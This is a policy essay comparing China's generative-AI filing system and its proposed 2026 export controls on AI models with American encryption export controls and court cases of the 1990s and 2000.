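Other Chinese regulations explain the AI system better. The procedure clearly comes from earlier filing systems. Chinese authorities have long kept them for construction projects, published books and the colours of cars, and in the early years of the internet they created one for noncommercial websites, while commercial websites needed a licence. The CAC set up its own for blockchain services in 2019. In a notice dated 9 November 2026, it announced that it was that day opening a single website for filing generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain, and closing the separate algorithm and blockchain systems. The CAC evidently regards all four as the same kind of procedure.

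Most of these older systems only recorded basic facts, though, so they do not explain why officials test chatbots. The security assessment is a better explanation. Sheehan thinks the self-assessments in the algorithm registry probably follow a 2018 CAC document on services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities", the phrase now used to determine who must file. Bit Wise adds that in the summer of 2023, before the new filing system had settled, officials relied on another assessment from 2018, for "new technology or new applications". The name of the website that opened in November 2026 contains both terms. The encryption hypothesis lacks this kind of evidence from shared wording.

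The motive for the filing system was content control. In 2016 the founder of ByteDance, whose app Toutiao used an algorithm to pick news for each reader, told a magazine that the company did not need an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily* responded in an editorial that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief all the more. By April 2018 the CAC had ordered app stores to stop offering Toutiao for three weeks. Sheehan argues that the Communist Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for choosing a news story, and that Toutiao had handed that choice to a program. The same worry extends to chatbots, which write the text as well as choosing it.

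In December 2022, Sheehan and Du compared the new registry with the government's first attempts to control the internet and social media, which looked clumsy until officials understood the industry well enough to tighten them. The second filing appeared within a year of that comparison.

Sun compares AI filing with licensing in other sectors, including telecommunications, pharmaceuticals, film, games and publishing. Film and publishing are the closest parallels, because officials review the content before the public sees it. Sun argues that AI filing is still new because it covers production inputs such as training data, whereas a film censor sees only the finished film. However, the encryption regulator was demanding security design reports years before anyone filed a chatbot, so Chinese officials already had experience of inspecting how a technology was made. Their purpose in doing so for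 AI, to control what the technology will say, is new.

### A statute still to come

The AI filing system is based on departmental rules, which the CAC can write and revise much faster than the legislature can pass a law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes China as the only jurisdiction to have made rules for each generation of AI as it arrived. China made those rules through administrative provisions. On 1 January 2026, a revised Cybersecurity Law brought AI into a national statute for the first time, but it set no detailed AI duties for companies.

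China still had no general AI law in November 2026. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, promised to speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The legislature had included AI in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but had not published an official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

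China regulated commercial encryption for twenty years before passing a statute on it, which ended prior approval for most products. An AI law could come much sooner. A model law drafted by scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposes licences for high-risk AI. If the legislature adopted that proposal, the AI statute would instead require some companies to get prior approval.

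## The American crypto wars and China's controls compared

The American disputes over encryption in the 1990s are usually called the crypto wars. The United States relaxed most of its controls in the same winter that China tried to enforce Order No. 273. American law controlled exports of encryption, but the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, a briefing for Congress last updated in January 2001, found no statutory restriction on using it inside the country. By contrast, companies in China could use only encryption programs that the state had approved.

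### Encryption as a munition

At the start of the 1990s, the State Department classed almost all encryption as a munition, so exporters had to register with the government and obtain a licence. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on applications. The department generally allowed exports with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and by the late 1990s a network of office computers could try them all within hours. Software companies complained that it was impractical to develop separate versions for Americans and foreigners, so the export limit also influenced what Americans could buy.

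The internet made the licensing system hard to apply. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Copies went onto American computer networks and soon spread abroad. The US Customs Service opened a criminal investigation in 1993 into whether this amounted to exporting a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging anyone. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book. Printed books did not need an export licence, and a reader abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program.

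In April 1993, while Customs was investigating Zimmermann, the White House announced the Clipper chip, an NSA design for encrypting telephone calls that would let police decrypt them. Each chip had its own permanent key. The government would split a copy of that key in two and give each half to a different federal agency. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing the key for that conversation, encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Investigators with legal authority could collect both halves, decrypt the block and use the conversation's key to listen.

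Using Clipper was voluntary, and the government hoped its own purchases would make the chip a standard. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the block's checksum was only 16 bits long. A user could generate random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 tries on average, and then make an encrypted call that investigators could not open. Few people wanted the chip anyway, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys the U.S. government held. In its letter of March 2000, China's regulator ruled out the kind of key escrow the U.S. government had spent years promoting.

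In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department and gave the Justice Department a vote on export policy. Companies could export products with keys of any length if the products had "key recovery", a later form of escrow. They could export 56-bit encryption without it if they promised to develop a recovery system within two years. The government had no law requiring escrow at home, so it was using export permission to get escrow built into products. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine that found a 56-bit key in under three days. Later that year the administration stopped requiring companies to promise a recovery system.

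### Source code in court

Three Americans sued over the controls. One of them, Daniel Bernstein, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. He argued that requiring a licence to publish it violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A federal court in California agreed, and in May 1999 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision two to one.

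The majority reasoned that source code is expression because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other. It said a government that licenses expression in advance must limit how long it can delay publication, provide prompt judicial review, and bear the burden of going to court and proving its case. The export rules had no firm deadlines for resolving disputes between agencies and gave a refused applicant no judicial review. The dissenting judge thought that most people used source code to protect their messages and that exporting it was closer to conduct than to speech.

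The engineer Philip Karn lost a similar case in Washington. The State Department had let a book of encryption code leave the country but refused a licence for a diskette with the same code. The court accepted the distinction, because code on a diskette would be easier for foreign intelligence services to use. It also refused to review the decision to class the diskette as a munition.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a textbook chapter containing code but needed licences for the software. He sued and lost in 1998. In April 2000 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed the decision and held that source code was protected speech, but said the government might still regulate code if it could show that the harm was real.

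The Congressional Research Service's chronology suggests that these cases played a smaller part in ending the controls than they are often credited with. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in September 1999 to rehear the case, but never reheard it because the government changed the rules. The Sixth Circuit ruled three months after the change. The risk of a binding defeat over source code may have influenced how the new rule treated source code, but the lawsuits are a less convincing explanation for freeing commercial products, which made up most of the trade.

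### The rule of 14 January 2000

*Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, let companies export encryption of any key length to non-government customers in any country, including China, except the seven that Washington listed as supporters of terrorism. The rule also excluded other sanctioned buyers.

An American company that wanted to sell a 128-bit product to a private firm in Shanghai first sent the bureau its technical specifications. Officials reviewed them to decide which category the product belonged in, a process the bureau called classification. The bureau said its purpose was "not to delay or deny a proposed transaction". Thirty days after submitting a complete request, the company could ship to any non-government customer unless the bureau had told it otherwise. It had to report certain sales afterwards. If it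 later released the same product with a longer key, it needed only a letter from a company official, not another review.

Selling to a foreign government still required a licence, unless the bureau had classed the product as "retail". To decide this, officials looked at how the company distributed the product, how many it sold, whether customers could modify it and how much support they needed.

Source code that anyone could use without paying a royalty needed no review. Its author only had to email the bureau the web address or a copy of the code by the time it was published. People who later downloaded the code and passed it on did not have to notify anyone. Posting code where a person in a sanctioned country might find it did not count as knowingly exporting it there. In February 2000 the department told Bernstein that he could put his program online.

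### Two retreats

Beijing's deadline for registering encryption software came seventeen days after the American rule took effect. Before that rule, an American company generally needed a licence to sell 128-bit encryption to an ordinary Chinese customer. Windows 2000, which the Chinese regulator cleared in March, had therefore faced obstacles from both governments.

American software companies could turn to an elected legislature. The Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act would have removed most export licensing and forbidden the government to require key escrow. The Clinton administration opposed the bill, but 258 of the 435 members of the House of Representatives sponsored it. However, the armed services and intelligence committees rewrote it to be much stricter, another committee added criminal penalties for supplying strong encryption to the Chinese military, and the House never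 voted on it. Even so, the risk of losing control of the issue gave the administration a reason to write its own rule first.

In China the organised opposition came from foreign companies and governments. Chinese businesses resisted mainly by ignoring the registration deadline, and none appears to have challenged the order in court. This made China's concession less secure than the American one, which was written into published regulations with definitions, deadlines and an appeal procedure. Foreign companies in China received a letter that left the order unchanged.

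The American and Chinese governments backed down for partly different reasons. Washington was restricting its own companies' sales while foreign competitors could increasingly offer the same encryption, so the controls reduced American companies' sales without reliably keeping encryption from anyone. Beijing could not enforce its order, which restricted what people in China could buy, and it wanted foreign votes on its trade status at the time.

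Both governments stopped controlling consumer products that use encryption but kept narrower controls. The United States still controlled sales to foreign governments, whose messages the NSA most wanted to read, and China still controlled products whose core function was encryption.

Chinese law later adopted some of the foreign approach. The American rule implemented changes to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement that China has not joined. The arrangement eases controls on encryption that is sold at retail and that users cannot easily change. In 2020 China's regulator used nearly the same two tests to explain which "mass consumption products" were exempt from licensing under the Cryptography Law. The regulator probably borrowed the tests, since the wording is so similar.

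### Announcement No. 48

China's newest AI controls concern exports, so they resemble the American controls more closely than domestic filing does. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that China bans or restricts for export (Announcement No. 48; 商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power.

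The ministries had already consulted industry. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) relayed a report in July that the commerce ministry was consulting the main AI and chip companies. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, quotes two lawyers who took part. They said the draft had changed over several months to keep up with the technology and had accommodated many of the companies' concerns, and that their clients now wanted clearer instructions. The post defends the policy, so it is unlikely to mention companies whose objections the ministries rejected.

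玉渊谭天 describes three targets. The first is data. China would ban exports of models trained on what its law calls "core data", the most sensitive class, and restrict exports of those trained on the less sensitive "important data", whatever the models' size. The second is use. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, would need a licence above a certain level of performance, and China would ban exports of those built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. The third is computing hardware, including chip design and the fast connections inside large computing clusters.

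For large models, the post mentions thresholds of 10^26 computing operations in training, 2 trillion parameters, and a ranking among the world's ten most capable models. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. The post does not specify whether a model must meet one threshold or all of them. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported only the 2 trillion figure.

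The commerce ministry's spokesperson said the test for what counts as an export was whether restricted technology moved from China to another country, and discussed the common cases.

| What a Chinese company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an app, a website or an API (a connection through which customers' software sends requests to the model) | Outside the controls |
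| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Export, with automatic licensing available |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Export, normally with a licence |
| Publishes the model openly for the first time | Export, with automatic licensing available |
| Has already published the model | Outside the controls |

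A foreign customer who uses a Chinese model through an API never holds the weights. The company can therefore earn money abroad and still cut that customer off.

Since 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce has also required companies to register before exporting any listed technology. They must register when they transfer ownership abroad, license technology for use abroad, or come under foreign control, and they must report the recipient, country, purpose and price. The requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Public comment closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final version of the catalogue by early December, so companies probably still have to register.

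Within six days, according to 玉渊谭天, the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, then released technology openly and licensed it abroad. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) called this state approval. The Chinese wording is closer to the announcement, which requests information and does not mention approval. But the CAC's domestic filing began on similar terms and became a licence in practice, so the difference between registration and approval could shrink. The only source for both registrations is an account friendly to the policy, and neither company immediately answered reporters' questions.

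### Comparing the two export systems

Announcement No. 48 resembles the American controls more closely than AI filing resembles encryption licensing. Both are export rules that do not restrict domestic use, and both sort products by technical thresholds, with an easier route for open publication. AI filing and encryption licensing share little beyond official testing of products.

There is also some evidence that the Chinese drafters knew the American rules. The ministry's spokesperson said China had consulted common international practice. In May 2025 CCID, a Chinese think tank, published a translation of a January 2025 American rule that controlled the weights of some unpublished AI models. CCID said it hoped to help Chinese government departments. Washington rescinded the rule that May. The rule and the Chinese proposal both used a threshold of 10^26 operations. The number probably came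 from the United States, but not necessarily from this rule, because American policymakers had been using it since 2023.

The motives look less alike. Washington restricted encryption because its spread would make foreign messages harder to read. The Chinese ministry says it wants to prevent misuse, and its proposed ban on technology for generating malicious code fits that aim. In the same announcement, it proposed restricting the engineering of factories that make at least 30,000 tonnes a year of polysilicon, the raw material of solar panels. The ministry's spokesperson explained that solar technology has a growing range of uses in defence and spaceflight. But protecting a commercial lead seems a more likely reason for a threshold based on factory output.

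China also presents its system as neutral between countries, unlike American rules that sort buyers by nationality. But members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would get easier treatment for some exports.

The analogy between weights and source code is weak. Bernstein could argue that his program expressed ideas because other cryptographers could read it, but nobody can read a model's weights in that way. Weights are closer to a compiled program, which a machine can run but people can learn very little from reading. Printing the weights, as people did with source code, would not work either, because a model with 2 trillion parameters would fill 2 billion pages at a thousand numbers to a page.

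Model weights are also easier to control before release than encryption software was. A competent programmer abroad could write an encryption program from a published description, so an export ban on the American version achieved little. Reproducing a very large model from a paper, however, requires a training run that few organisations can afford.

A Chinese company that objects to the AI controls would get much less help from the courts than the American plaintiffs did. Under the Administrative Litigation Law, it can sue over some individual decisions, including a refused licence, but it cannot ask a court to strike down a regulation. For items covered by the 2020 Export Control Law, which include encryption, the government's own review of a refusal is final. American courts also declined to review which products belonged on the munitions list. The plaintiffs had more success arguing that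 the licensing system itself was unconstitutional, a kind of claim that Chinese courts do not hear.

The companies may have another kind of influence, because the government wants them to succeed as exporters. China's 1999 encryption rules mainly hurt foreign suppliers, whereas the AI proposal would restrict Chinese exporters, much as the American controls restricted American software companies. This influence may explain why the ministry devotes so much of its explanations to what companies would still be allowed to do.

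Neither government could recall copies already in circulation. Customs investigated Zimmermann for years while people abroad went on using PGP, and the 2000 rule placed no requirements on people who passed on public source code. China's proposal would not apply to models already published, but its requirements for new ones are stricter than the American rule's. An American author could publish as soon as he had sent a notice, whereas a Chinese company would need a licence, even if the ministry expects to issue it almost immediately. An automatic licence can be made discretionary without changing what counts as an export.

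In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), Catherine Thorbecke concluded that Beijing was making clear it could shut off the outflow of Chinese AI models but was not doing so. If it did, foreign companies could keep running and modifying the models they had already downloaded, but they would not get the next versions.
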